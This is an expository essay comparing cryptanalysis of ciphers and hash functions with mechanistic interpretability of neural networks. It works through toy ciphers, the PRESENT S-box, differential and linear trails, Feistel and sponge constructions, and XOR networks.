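# What Cryptanalysis Can Teach Mechanistic Interpretability About Hard-to-Read Networks

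## What cryptanalysts and interpretability researchers each try to find out

Cryptanalysts look for ways to find structure in a cipher or hash function faster than by trying every key or input. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations that its weights and activations carry out. Ciphers and networks both put data through many repeated steps of mixing and nonlinear transformation, and their inputs and outputs alone reveal very little about what happens in between. Interpretability researchers might therefore borrow from cryptanalysis, which is the older field. How much they can borrow depends on what each group knows at the start and what it would accept as an answer.

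### Ciphers and hash functions

Many ciphers rely on XOR, written ⊕, an operation on two bits that gives 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. On strings it works position by position, so 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. XORing with the same string again restores the original (1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011), which makes XOR a convenient way to mix in a key. Cryptanalysts call the XOR of two inputs, or of two outputs, their difference.

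The parity of a set of bits is their XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. For example, the four bits of 1011 have parity 1, and the last two have parity 0. Flipping any bit in the set flips the parity, so computing it requires every bit in the set.

A block cipher uses a secret key to turn a block of readable data, the plaintext, into a block of the same size, the ciphertext. *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), published by the US standards agency NIST, defines a block cipher as a family of permutations of blocks, from which the key selects one. Under any given key, different plaintexts produce different ciphertexts, so a receiver who has the key can recover the plaintext.

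Take a toy cipher on six-bit blocks. Each round, meaning one repetition of the basic step, XORs the block with a six-bit round key, replaces each half of the block by means of a small lookup table, and shifts all six bits one place to the left, with the leftmost bit moving to the right-hand end. The lookup table is the cipher's S-box:

| In | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
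| Out | 000 | 101 | 011 | 010 | 110 | 001 | 100 | 111 |

With plaintext 100110 and round key 010011, the XOR gives 110101. The S-box turns 110 into 100 and 101 into 001, and the shift turns 100001 into 000011. A second round, with round key 101000, gives the ciphertext 010100. The S-box is the only nonlinear step. Without it, every ciphertext bit would be a parity of plaintext and key bits, and a few known plaintext-ciphertext pairs would reduce the cipher to a set of linear equations.

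The toy cipher is not secure, because anyone could try all 4,096 pairs of round keys. AES works on 128-bit blocks and runs 10, 12 or 14 rounds for keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, respectively. Cryptanalysts often start with a reduced-round version, which has fewer rounds than the full cipher, and test how many rounds a method can break.

A hash function reduces an input of any length to a short string of fixed length, called the digest, without using a key. A simple way to hash a message is to cut it into four-bit pieces and XOR them together, so that 1011 0110 0001 gives 1100. This is a bad hash because reordering the pieces leaves the digest unchanged, and anyone can easily write another message that gives 1100. Designers of cryptographic hash functions, such as MD5 with its 128-bit digest, mix in each piece over many steps to try to stop people from finding an input that gives a particular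 digest, or two inputs with the same digest.

### Networks and what their readers look for

A neural network also works in steps, called layers. A layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds constants, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting numbers, called the layer's activations, depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

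XOR makes a good first specimen. It is the simplest Boolean function that a single-layer network cannot compute, a result for which *The XOR Problem* gives two proofs. One hidden layer with two units is enough. For input bits x₁ and x₂, let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

On input 00, both units and the output are 0. On 01 and 10, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1. On 11, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 0.

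Larger networks usually have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so each layer modifies the data instead of replacing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the running total at any depth equals the initial representation of the input plus everything the components have added. This makes it much easier to split a computation into contributions.

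Interpretability researchers hope to find features and circuits. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects the network's behaviour with respect to that concept. In practice this structure is often a direction, and *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025) defines a feature that way. A circuit is a set of components in the network's computational graph, along with the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. In the XOR network, h₂ is a feature that equals 1 exactly when both bits are 1, and the circuit is the whole network.

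*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to start. Researchers can take the network apart and ask what each piece does, or they can start from a concept and search for pieces that correspond to it. The usual tool for the concept-first search is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given quantity from the activations. A linear probe on h₁ and h₂ would find AND, which is h₂ itself, but not x₁, because the inputs 01 and 10 produce identical activations. It would also find OR, as h₁ − h₂, although no unit holds OR and the probe alone cannot show whether the network uses it. The output equals the count of ones (h₁) minus twice AND, but it also equals OR minus AND. The first description is favoured because ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the units' own axes matter to the computation in a way that other directions do not. Barez and colleagues call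 such a set of axes a privileged basis.

Researchers use interventions to test an explanation, changing activations and watching the output. If h₂ cancels the count when both bits are 1, then forcing h₂ to zero on input 11 should produce 2, and it does. Activation patching is a common variant in which researchers copy an activation from one run of the network into another. *Position* (2026) lists assumptions behind such experiments: that the components under test account for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the measured behaviour reflects the property of interest. Anyone can check these assumptions by hand for two hidden units, but in a large model they usually remain unverified.

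### A known algorithm, or known weights

In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, including one that the system must not require secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security must depend only on the choice of keys and that designers should treat everything else as public. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon based his mathematics on the same assumption, that "the enemy knows the system being used". He thought this pessimistic and therefore safe, but also realistic in the long run, since a system's users must expect the enemy to find it out. Under this assumption, the receiver differs from the cryptanalyst only in knowing which key is in use.

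A cryptanalyst attacking AES has the entire algorithm, which NIST sets out in about fifteen pages, but lacks the key, which may be 128 bits long. An interpretability researcher usually has white-box access, meaning they can see the network's whole mechanism, including its weights, but lacks a similarly short description of the algorithm it implements.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program. The weights correspond to the binary, the activations to the contents of memory, and a feature to an unnamed variable. The comparison makes the researcher's task look slightly easier than it is, because a binary usually comes from source code that some programmer understood. As the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* explains,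 software goes from plans to source code to binary, whereas training turns an objective directly into a network.

This difference limits what interpretability can borrow from cryptanalysis. A cryptanalyst can take a published S-box and calculate how input differences will propagate through it. An interpretability researcher cannot start there, because the counterpart of the S-box is part of what the research has to find. Shannon did allow for a cryptanalyst who is unsure of the system. If the cipher might be one of three types, the analyst treats the type as part of the key and assigns each possibility a probability. This method requires a list of candidates, and nobody has one for the algorithms a trained network might have learned.

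When a company lets people query a network but keeps the weights private, outsiders have black-box access, meaning they see only inputs and outputs. If they also know the architecture, they are in roughly the same position as a cryptanalyst, who knows the form of the function but not the numbers in it.

### Four goals

When people say that someone has "broken" a cipher or "understood" a network, they may mean any of four achievements. The first is correctly predicting the output for an input not seen before. The second is telling outputs from random data better than by guessing, using a test called a distinguisher. The third is recovering hidden parameters, such as a cipher's key or a network's weights. The fourth is explaining the mechanism, which means describing the steps from input to output in terms a person can follow and check.

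If a cipher's algorithm is known, anyone who recovers the key can predict every output, and anyone who can predict outputs can distinguish them from random ones. The reverse is not true. Suppose an otherwise strong cipher leaves every block beginning with a 0 bit unchanged. An observer would notice at once that the output was not random, and could predict it for half of all blocks, without knowing anything about the key.

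The ladder does not include explanation. A network's owner has every parameter and can predict every output by running the network, but may still be unable to explain how it works. Reading the AES standard is enough to explain every step of the cipher, but not to decrypt messages without the key. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gave his standard for explanation in an interview with Daniel Filan. He wants to know which algorithms a network runs to get from its inputs, through a series of intermediate results, to its output.

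*ALICE* (2025) shows that finding the key and explaining how a network found it are different goals, even for a simple puzzle. It describes a network that solves substitution ciphers, in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another. One version represents the permutation of the alphabet explicitly at its output, so researchers can read the key directly. To extract the key from an ordinary transformer, they would have to search its attention maps, which record how strongly each position in the text draws on the others. Twelve layers of twelve heads produce 144 maps per example, too many for reliable extraction, according to the paper. Researchers could also match the ciphertext to the network's answer letter by letter, provided the network translates each letter consistently. None of these methods reveals how the network reached the solution, which the paper investigates with probes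 and by decoding from intermediate layers.

In several published cases where ciphers and networks meet, a network pursues one goal and the people who study it pursue another:

| Case | Goal of the attack or the network | Goal of those who read the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Differential and linear cryptanalysis of DES (the older US standard) and AES | Distinguishing, as a step towards recovering the key | No network involved |
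| Network trained on weakened encryption with Speck, a lightweight cipher | Distinguishing | Explaining the mechanism |
| Network trained on power measurements from a chip | Recovering hidden parameters | Explaining the mechanism |
| Transformers trained on pseudorandom generators | Predicting outputs | Explaining the mechanism |
| Hand-built network that computes MD5 | Computing a function its builder chose | Explaining the mechanism |
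| Recovering a network's weights from its outputs | Recovering hidden parameters | None: the weights are the prize |

Cryptographers also have theorems about pseudorandom functions, which are keyed functions that no efficient observer of inputs and outputs can tell from random ones. These theorems apply directly to predicting a function's behavior, or distinguishing it from a random function, from its inputs and outputs alone. Further argument is needed to derive any limit on what someone who holds a network's weights can explain.

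### Senses of "hard to read"

Shannon distinguished secrecy due to missing information from secrecy due to the work needed to break a cipher. Given 15 letters of text encrypted with a substitution cipher, many messages and keys remain about equally likely, and no amount of work can decide between them. Given 50 letters, there is usually one solution, and the only obstacle is the work of finding it. The distinction extends naturally to neural networks. A researcher who has a network's weights is missing no information about its behaviour, so only the work of understanding it remains. That work may be hard for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

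A network may be too large to understand. The biggest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Olah does not think size makes understanding impossible, since compiled operating systems are also very large and people often understand them eventually. But he warns against expecting a short explanation. Summarising the computation behind a long answer also remains difficult. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one particular token, which is a word or piece of a word.

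A network's contents may also be mixed together. A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several concepts that seem unrelated. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than its activations have dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. There is some reason to hope that the mixing is less thorough in a network than in a cipher, because it is a by-product of training rather than a deliberate part of the design.

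Somebody may also have hidden the mechanism on purpose. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but its text reveals as little as possible. The simplest example for a network is to shuffle the units of a hidden layer and rearrange the weights to match, which leaves every output unchanged. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) applies permutations and linear transformations of this kind to the language model GPT-2-small and measures how well the standard interpretability tools still work. Companies use these transformations as a light privacy measure for models in the cloud, but they are not very secure. The paper cites an attack that reversed permutations of the hidden states with near-perfect accuracy.

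The remaining possibility is that no shorter description exists. A yes-or-no function of 20 bits corresponds to a table of 1,048,576 answers. In any fixed language, there are so few short descriptions that fewer than one such table in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than the table itself. If a network has memorised a table with no shorter description, a reader can only copy the table out.

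A function can look random and still have a short description. With its two round keys fixed, the toy cipher is a table of 64 six-bit entries, or 384 bits, with no visible pattern. Yet you can generate the whole table from 24 bits for the S-box, 12 for the round keys and a sentence of instructions. Someone who has only the table can predict every output but would still have to work out the S-box.

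## The round of a cipher and the layer of a network compared

Each round of the toy cipher adds a key, looks up two table entries and shifts the bits. An AES round has four operations, one more than the toy cipher's, and most of them have a rough counterpart in a transformer layer.

### An AES round beside a transformer layer

AES arranges its 16-byte block as a grid of four rows and four columns. NIST specifies four operations for a round. SubBytes replaces each byte using a 256-entry S-box. ShiftRows rotates the second row by one place, the third by two and the fourth by three. MixColumns multiplies each column by a fixed matrix, so every new byte depends on all four old bytes in the column. AddRoundKey XORs the whole grid with a 128-bit round key. AES also adds a round key before the first round and omits MixColumns from the last.

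Suppose two plaintexts differ in a single byte. SubBytes changes both versions of that byte, but they stay different because the S-box never maps two different bytes to the same value. MixColumns then spreads the difference to all four bytes of one column. In the next round, ShiftRows moves those four bytes into separate columns and MixColumns spreads each difference through its column, so all 16 bytes differ. *Column-parity mixing layers* calls steps like MixColumns mixing layers and finds them in most modern block ciphers.

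A transformer's activations also form a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each dimension. Attention moves information between columns. For each token, it scores that token and the ones before it, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of numbers from those tokens. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each column separately, with a weight matrix before and after its nonlinear function. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the existing activations. Most transformers also normalise the activations, or rescale them to a standard size.

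Neither field uses the matching below as a formal mapping. It is an interpretation, and every row is loose somewhere.

| AES | Transformer | Where the match fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SubBytes, with one S-box for all 16 bytes | Nonlinear function in the MLP, the same for every token | The S-box is invertible, while ReLU sends all negative numbers to zero |
| ShiftRows, which moves bytes between columns | Attention | Bytes take the same route whatever the data, while attention's weights depend on the text |
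| MixColumns, which mixes within a column | Weight matrices in the MLP | AES has one published 4 × 4 matrix, while training sets large matrices separately for each layer |
| AddRoundKey | Biases, or all the learned parameters | A short key generates every round key, while nothing comparable generates the weights |

A round key has two counterparts in a network. It resembles the biases in form, because the cipher adds it to its state as a constant, just as a layer adds its biases. But the key also selects one function from a family, and in a network all the parameters together do that.

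Shannon explained why a cipher needs secret material on both sides of its mixing. If the only secret comes before a publicly known mixing step, an enemy can undo the mixing and attack the simple cipher that remains. AES follows this rule by adding a round key before the first round and another at the end of the last. Networks have no such protection, so if every layer is invertible, anyone who holds the weights can run the whole network backwards.

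### Confusion and diffusion

Diffusion is one of two methods Shannon proposed to frustrate an analyst who relies on statistics. It spreads the statistical structure of a message over long combinations of letters. In his example, each new letter is the sum of several successive message letters, modulo 26, which makes the single-letter frequencies nearly equal. The text keeps all its redundancy, but the analyst needs far more of it to find a pattern. Textbooks now usually describe diffusion in terms of changes, as *Diffusion and Confusion* does: changing one character of the plaintext should change several characters of the ciphertext.

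Confusion complicates the relation between the ciphertext's statistics and the key. In a simple substitution cipher, the most common ciphertext letter probably stands for E, so the analyst can work out one entry of the key without knowing the others. In a cipher with good confusion, each statistic depends on many parts of the key at once, so the analyst has to solve for them all together.

Shannon's definitions of confusion and diffusion apply to a cipher as a whole, though people often assign confusion to the S-boxes and diffusion to the mixing steps, which is a handy way to remember the parts of AES. Diffusion carries over to networks fairly well, since the prediction after a long text may depend on any word in it. Confusion carries over less well because it would describe how complex the relationship between the weights and the outputs is, which matters to someone trying to recover the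 weights but not to someone who already has them.

Shannon suggested alternating two simple operations whose order matters to get thorough mixing. He compared this to repeatedly rolling and folding pastry dough. For text, he suggested rearranging the letters and then alternating substitutions with linear operations. Linear and nonlinear steps must alternate in both ciphers and networks because two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one.

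### Pope's argument

Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, described the resemblance between ciphers and neural networks in a 2025 essay, *Why are neural networks and cryptographic ciphers so similar?* He discussed it again in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel summarised the argument as convergent evolution. A hash function has to let each piece of input scramble the whole result, and a network has to let each piece of information change the meaning of the others, so both need to mix everything with everything. Pope compared this mixing to stirring cake batter first one way and then the other.

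Patel pointed out, and Pope agreed, that ciphers and networks are built for opposite purposes. Cryptographers make structured data look random, while people train networks to extract structure from data that may look random, such as protein sequences.

Pope speculated that a network with random weights might make a reasonable cipher. That seems doubtful for the networks people use. With weights of the usual size, a small change to the input normally makes a small change to the output, which a cipher's designer must prevent.

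Readers raised objections when jxmorris12 (2026) posted the essay to the forum Hacker News. One anonymous reader suggested that the two designs resemble each other because engineers optimise both for the same hardware. This could explain the grids and the identical operations on many bytes or tokens at once, but not the alternation of linear and nonlinear steps, which the algebra requires on any hardware. Another reader pointed out that many modern ciphers do not mix the message. They generate a random-looking string from the key and a counter, and XOR the message with it. Pope's argument still applies to the generator, which has to mix its own inputs thoroughly.

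### Recurrent networks and sponges

Transformers process a whole stretch of text at once, while the older recurrent networks process it one token at a time. At each step, a recurrent network uses the same weights to combine the next token with a fixed-size state that it carries forward. Pope's essay compares this to how some hash functions work, and jxmorris12's *The surprising structural similarities between neural networks and cryptographic ciphers* quotes his description of it as "structurally identical to the Sponge construction".

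Keccak Team's *The sponge and duplex constructions* describes a sponge as a way to turn a fixed-length function into one that accepts input and produces output of any length. The sponge absorbs the message block by block, XORing each block into part of the state and applying the function to the whole state. To produce output, it reads the same part of the state, applies the function again, and repeats until it has enough bits.

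The toy cipher's S-box and shift, without the keys, make a tiny sponge. Start with the state 000000 and absorb the message 101 110 through the left half:

- XOR in 101 to get 101000. The S-box and shift turn this into 010000.
- XOR in 110 to get 100000. The S-box and shift turn this into 100001.
- Read off 100. The S-box and shift turn the state into 101011.
- Read off 101, which completes the digest 100101.

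A recurrent network that reads a sentence and then writes a translation goes through the same two phases. The sponge differs in having a right half of the state that no message block enters directly and no output leaves directly. In a real sponge, the security depends on the size of this hidden part. Recurrent networks usually have no such part. Their weights can carry each token into any part of the state, and their designers want the useful contents of the state to reach the output.

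A hash function must let the first block of a long message affect the digest as strongly as the last, whereas a recurrent network can discard information about early tokens that does not help its predictions. If the network's state has a fixed size, it eventually has to discard some.

### Undoing a function that has no inverse

A receiver has to be able to reverse every round of a block cipher. AES achieves this by making each operation invertible. The Feistel construction, which DES uses, achieves it for any function f at all. Split the block into halves x and y, and replace

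(x, y) with (x, y + f(x)).

Because x has not changed, we can undo the step by computing f(x) again and subtracting it from the second half, without running f backwards.

On bits, XOR is both addition and subtraction. Let f output 111 if at least two of its three input bits are 1, and 000 otherwise. This f has no inverse, because its eight possible inputs map to only two outputs. With x = 110 and y = 011, f(x) is 111, so the step gives (110, 011 ⊕ 111) = (110, 100). The receiver sees 110, computes f(110) = 111 again, and recovers y as 100 ⊕ 111 = 011. A cipher then swaps the halves, so the next round changes the half that this round left unchanged.

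Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, used the same arithmetic to save memory during training. Networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to find how each weight affected the error. The calculation needs the activations of every layer, so the usual procedure stores them all, and memory use grows with depth. The reversible network, or RevNet, splits the activations into halves x₁ and x₂ and computes

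y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁),

where F and G are small networks. Going backwards, x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁) and then x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂). The training program can therefore discard the activations of most layers and rebuild them when it needs them. Layers that shrink the image lose information, so the program still has to store their inputs.

The saving requires about a third more arithmetic in theory, and closer to half more on the graphics processors of the time. The constraint barely affected accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, the RevNet had an error rate of 23.10%, compared with 23.01% for an ordinary residual network of about the same size.

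Pope presents RevNets as a case of machine learning importing a construction from ciphers, but Gomez and colleagues cite no work on ciphers in the RevNets paper and credit NICE, an earlier generative model. NICE's basic step is a Feistel step on real numbers. Its designers wanted invertibility so that they could calculate the probability of a data point. The step also preserves volume, which helped with that calculation and is a condition in Shannon's formal definition of a mixing transformation. The two fields may well have reached the construction separately, which would fit Pope's larger argument about convergence better than borrowing would.

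### What keeps a network readable

Pope also argued that networks are easier to interpret than ciphers mainly because they are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient descent works only if the network has a meaningful derivative, and residual connections and normalisation keep that derivative simple. Pope noted that cryptanalysts can differentiate a cipher too, by working with bits, where addition is XOR. This is differential cryptanalysis, and cipher designers try to make it fail by turning small input differences into large output differences.

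This is a convincing account of why networks can be trained. Gomez and colleagues likewise explain residual connections as a way to keep gradients from exploding or vanishing in deep networks. They don't claim that the connections make the trained network easier to read.

Pope said that ciphers lack residual connections of this kind, but his own example of the Feistel construction has something very close to one. Call the two starting halves z₀ and z₁, and let each round produce a new half, zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ₋₁ ⊕ fᵢ(zᵢ). After five rounds,

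z₆ = z₀ ⊕ f₁(z₁) ⊕ f₃(z₃) ⊕ f₅(z₅).

In DES, the final half equals a starting half plus everything that three of the rounds added to it. A transformer's residual stream has the same form, so DES splits into contributions just as exactly as a transformer does. But a cryptanalyst learns very little from this split, so additive structure alone is not enough to make a mechanism readable.

The size of the contributions probably matters more. If a layer adds a vector of length 0.1 to a running total of length 1, the total turns by less than six degrees, and a direction that carried some meaning before the layer will mostly still carry it afterwards. Bits have no equivalent of a small addition. XORing one half of a cipher's block with a random-looking string flips about 50% of its bits, so the old and new versions are nearly uncorrelated. Training has to make a transformer's additions small and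 its directions keep their meaning, because the residual connection doesn't guarantee either.

Normalisation can make a network harder to interpret. It divides the running total by a measure of its size, so the effect of each contribution on the output depends on all the others. Researchers who want to add up separate contributions often have to hold that divisor fixed.

Gradient descent is a stronger candidate for what makes networks easier to read than ciphers, but it explains how a network comes to work, not why we can read it. A reader in jxmorris12's thread argued that learning is possible because a network mixes imperfectly. Some information about which weights need to change survives all the later layers, whereas a cipher's designer tries to prevent any such information from surviving. However, a gradient can improve a weight without revealing what the weight is for. Readability doesn't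 require training either. The two-unit XOR network is easy to explain, although it has no residual connections or normalisation and its weights can be chosen without gradient descent.

### Real numbers, rounding and repetition

The XOR network also shows how working with real numbers changes a function, because the network accepts inputs other than bits. If both inputs are 0.5, it outputs 1, although XOR of two equal bits is always 0. The formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ also computes XOR on bits, but it gives 0.5 for the same inputs. XOR is defined only for bits, so its definition doesn't determine which output is right.

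*Deep Neural Cryptography (2026)* comes with code that writes AES as a neural network, so a network's weights and layers can express a cipher. But the research abstract in Schneier on Security's *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems* (2025) stresses that ciphers are designed for bits, while networks work on real numbers. A straightforward translation loses its security when someone gives it inputs that are not bits.

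Ciphers also have to be exact. A receiver with one wrong bit in an AES key gets nonsense. RevNets rebuild their activations with small rounding errors that accumulate from layer to layer, but Gomez and colleagues found that these errors had almost no effect on training or final accuracy. For exact reconstruction, they suggested fixed-point arithmetic, which limits numbers to a fixed set of evenly spaced values.

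Because of this tolerance, an approximate description of a network layer may be slightly off on every input and still predict the network's behaviour well. Cryptanalysts use approximations too, but theirs are simple formulas that give the right bit somewhat more often than chance.

AES repeats nearly the same round, with a new round key each time. A cryptanalyst who has worked out how differences pass through one round can reuse the result for the next, and can practise on a shortened cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on a shortened AES. According to Aumasson's *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the attack covers seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 and does not threaten the full cipher. The layers of a transformer share a layout, but training gives each one its own weights. A researcher who has explained the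 third layer can reuse the method on the fourth, but usually has to work out what that layer computes from scratch.

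## Differential and linear cryptanalysis, from DES to AES

In *A Tutorial on Linear and Differential Cryptanalysis*, Heys ranks these methods as the two most significant attacks on block ciphers. Both exploit the repetition of a cipher's rounds by following a simple pattern from one round to the next. The pattern is the difference between two messages encrypted under the same key in differential cryptanalysis, and the parity of some bits of a single message in linear cryptanalysis. XORing in a key or rearranging bits affects either pattern in the same way for every message. Only the S-box makes the result uncertain, so the analysis starts there.

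### One S-box, two tables

*PRESENT* (Bogdanov, Knudsen and colleagues, 2007) introduces a cipher for devices too small to run AES comfortably, such as RFID tags. The cipher's S-box maps four bits to four bits, so it is small enough to work through by hand. In the table below, each four-bit value is written as one hexadecimal digit (A is 1010 and F is 1111), and bits are numbered from the right, starting at 0.

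| x | S(x) | S(x) ⊕ S(x ⊕ 1) | Bit 0 of x | Parity of bits 0 and 2 of S(x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | C | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | D | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | B | D | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | A | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | D | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | D | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | E | D | 1 | 1 |
| A | F | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
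| E | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The inputs 0 and 1 differ only in bit 0. Their outputs are C and 5, and C ⊕ 5 = 9. The third column gives the output difference from flipping bit 0 of each input. It is always 3, 7, 9 or D, each for 4 of the 16 inputs, so a guess of 9 is right a quarter of the time. Doing the same for every input difference produces the difference distribution table, which zkSecurity prints for this S-box.

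Differences are useful because the key cancels out of them. If two messages reach an S-box as a and b, the S-box inputs are a ⊕ k and b ⊕ k, and the XOR of those inputs is a ⊕ b whatever k is. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, contrasts this with tracing one message through DES, where unknown key bits enter at every S-box and the analyst soon loses track of the message's values.

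The last two columns of the table show a linear approximation. Bit 0 of the input agrees with the parity of output bits 0 and 2 only when x is 3, 6, 9 or A. They agree for 4 inputs and disagree for 12, so the correlation is (4 − 12)/16 = −1/2. A negative correlation is as useful to the analyst as a positive one of the same size, because the formula's answer can be flipped. XORing an unknown key bit into the input can reverse the sign of the correlation but can't change its size. The linear approximation table lists these correlations for every choice of input and output bits.

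In *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher*, Matsui (1994) computed these tables for the eight S-boxes of DES, which map six bits to four. The largest correlation in magnitude is −5/8, in the fifth S-box, where one input bit equals the parity of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 inputs.

### Trails through several rounds

A PRESENT round XORs in a round key, applies the S-box to each of 16 four-bit pieces, numbered from 0 on the right, and rearranges the 64 bits. If two plaintexts differ only in the lowest bits of pieces 0 and 1, each of those pieces' S-boxes turns the difference of 1 into a difference of 3 with probability 1/4. When both do, the rearrangement moves the four differing bits to pieces 0 and 4, giving each a difference of 3. In the next round, each of those pieces' S-boxes turns 3 back into 1 with probability 1/8. If both do, the rearrangement returns the difference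 to the lowest bits of pieces 0 and 1.

This chain of differences is a trail, and the S-boxes with a nonzero input difference are its active S-boxes. Multiplying the four probabilities gives (1/4)² × (1/8)² = 2⁻¹⁰ for the two rounds. Because the trail ends with the difference it started with, an analyst can repeat it until the probability becomes too low to use. Bogdanov and colleagues give a probability of 2⁻²⁵ for five rounds. They tested the two-round trail with 100 independent sets of subkeys and 2²³ chosen pairs of plaintexts, and the observed probability matched the prediction. An analyst needs about 1/p pairs to see a trail of probability p occur once.

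Linear approximations chain in much the same way. Bit 0 of piece 0 has correlation −1/2 with the parity of output bits 0 and 2. The rearrangement sends those two bits to the lowest positions of pieces 0 and 8. Applying the same approximation to both pieces links one plaintext bit to the parity of four bits after the second round. Three S-boxes are active, so the correlation is (−1/2)³ = −1/8, up to a sign that depends on the key.

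The rule behind this multiplication is Matsui's piling-up lemma. Write +1 when an approximation holds and −1 when it fails, so that its correlation is the average of these numbers. XORing two approximations that share an intermediate parity cancels that parity. The combined approximation holds when both parts hold or both fail, so its +1 or −1 is the product of theirs. For independent quantities the average of a product is the product of the averages. Hence, for n approximations,

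c = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

Matsui states the lemma in probabilities, as 1/2 + 2ⁿ⁻¹(p₁ − 1/2)…(pₙ − 1/2), which is equivalent to multiplying the correlations, since pᵢ = (1 + cᵢ)/2. Using the −5/8 approximation in the first and third rounds of three-round DES gives a correlation of 25/64, or about 0.39, so the resulting formula holds about 70% of the time.

Suppose an analyst has N plaintext-ciphertext pairs and an approximation with correlation c. The two sides of the approximation should agree about cN more times than they disagree, or the reverse, depending on the key. Chance alone produces an imbalance of about √N, so the analyst needs at least about 1/c² pairs for the signal to exceed the noise. Matsui calculated that 1/c² pairs let the analyst guess the corresponding parity of key bits with 84.1% success, and that 4/c² pairs raise this to 97.7%. For five rounds of DES, where the correlation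 is about 0.038, 97.7% success takes 2,800 pairs.

So an extra active S-box multiplies the data an attack needs by four if its correlation is 1/2 in linear cryptanalysis or its difference probability is 1/4 in differential cryptanalysis. Adding a round takes the designer little work, but the analyst's work grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

### Independence, and trails with the same ends

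These multiplications assume that what happens at one S-box is independent of what happens at the others. Coppersmith acknowledges that the events are dependent, but thinks that treating them as independent simplifies the analysis without materially changing the result for DES.

Analysts usually justify multiplying the round probabilities by assuming that each round key is fresh and random. The values entering a round would then be uniformly distributed whatever had happened earlier, and the product would be exactly the trail's average probability over all keys. But real users encrypt under one key, from which the cipher derives every round key. Analysts therefore often also assume that, for most keys, the probability of getting from a given input difference to a given output difference is about the same as its average over all keys. *Plateau Characteristics* (Daemen and Rijmen, 2007) reports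 that people have seen this hold in toy ciphers, but not in DES or in another cipher in practical use, IDEA.

An analyst sees only the two ends of a trail. Many trails may start from the same plaintext difference and finish at the same ciphertext difference, and their probabilities add. Similarly, the correlation between an input parity and an output parity is the sum of the contributions of every linear trail between them, but these contributions have signs, so trails can cancel (Stoffelen and Daemen, 2018, *Column Parity Mixers*). For a fixed key, this sum is exact and needs no assumption of independence. The result becomes approximate when the analyst keeps one trail and ignores the others. In the two-round PRESENT example, only one trail joins the two ends, so the correlation is exactly 1/8 in size for every key.

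Cancellation is easy to see in an artificial cipher adapted from one that Stoffelen and Daemen use. The cipher passes a four-bit input through PRESENT's S-box, XORs the result with a four-bit key, and applies the inverse S-box. Bit 0 of the input has a correlation of size 1/2 with four parities of the first S-box's output bits and no correlation with the others, so four trails connect it to bit 0 of the final output. The inverse S-box has the same correlations in reverse, so each trail contributes 1/4 in size to the correlation between the two bits, and the key bits in its parity determine the sign.

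| Key | Bits 0, 2 | Bits 0, 1, 2 | Bits 0, 2, 3 | Bits 0, 1, 2, 3 | Total correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0000 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | 1 |
| 0001 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1 |
| 0010 | +1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |

With key 0000, the two S-boxes undo each other, so the bit is unchanged. With 0001 it always flips, and with 0010 these two bits are uncorrelated. Someone who had found only one of the four trails would wrongly predict a correlation of magnitude 1/4 for all three keys.

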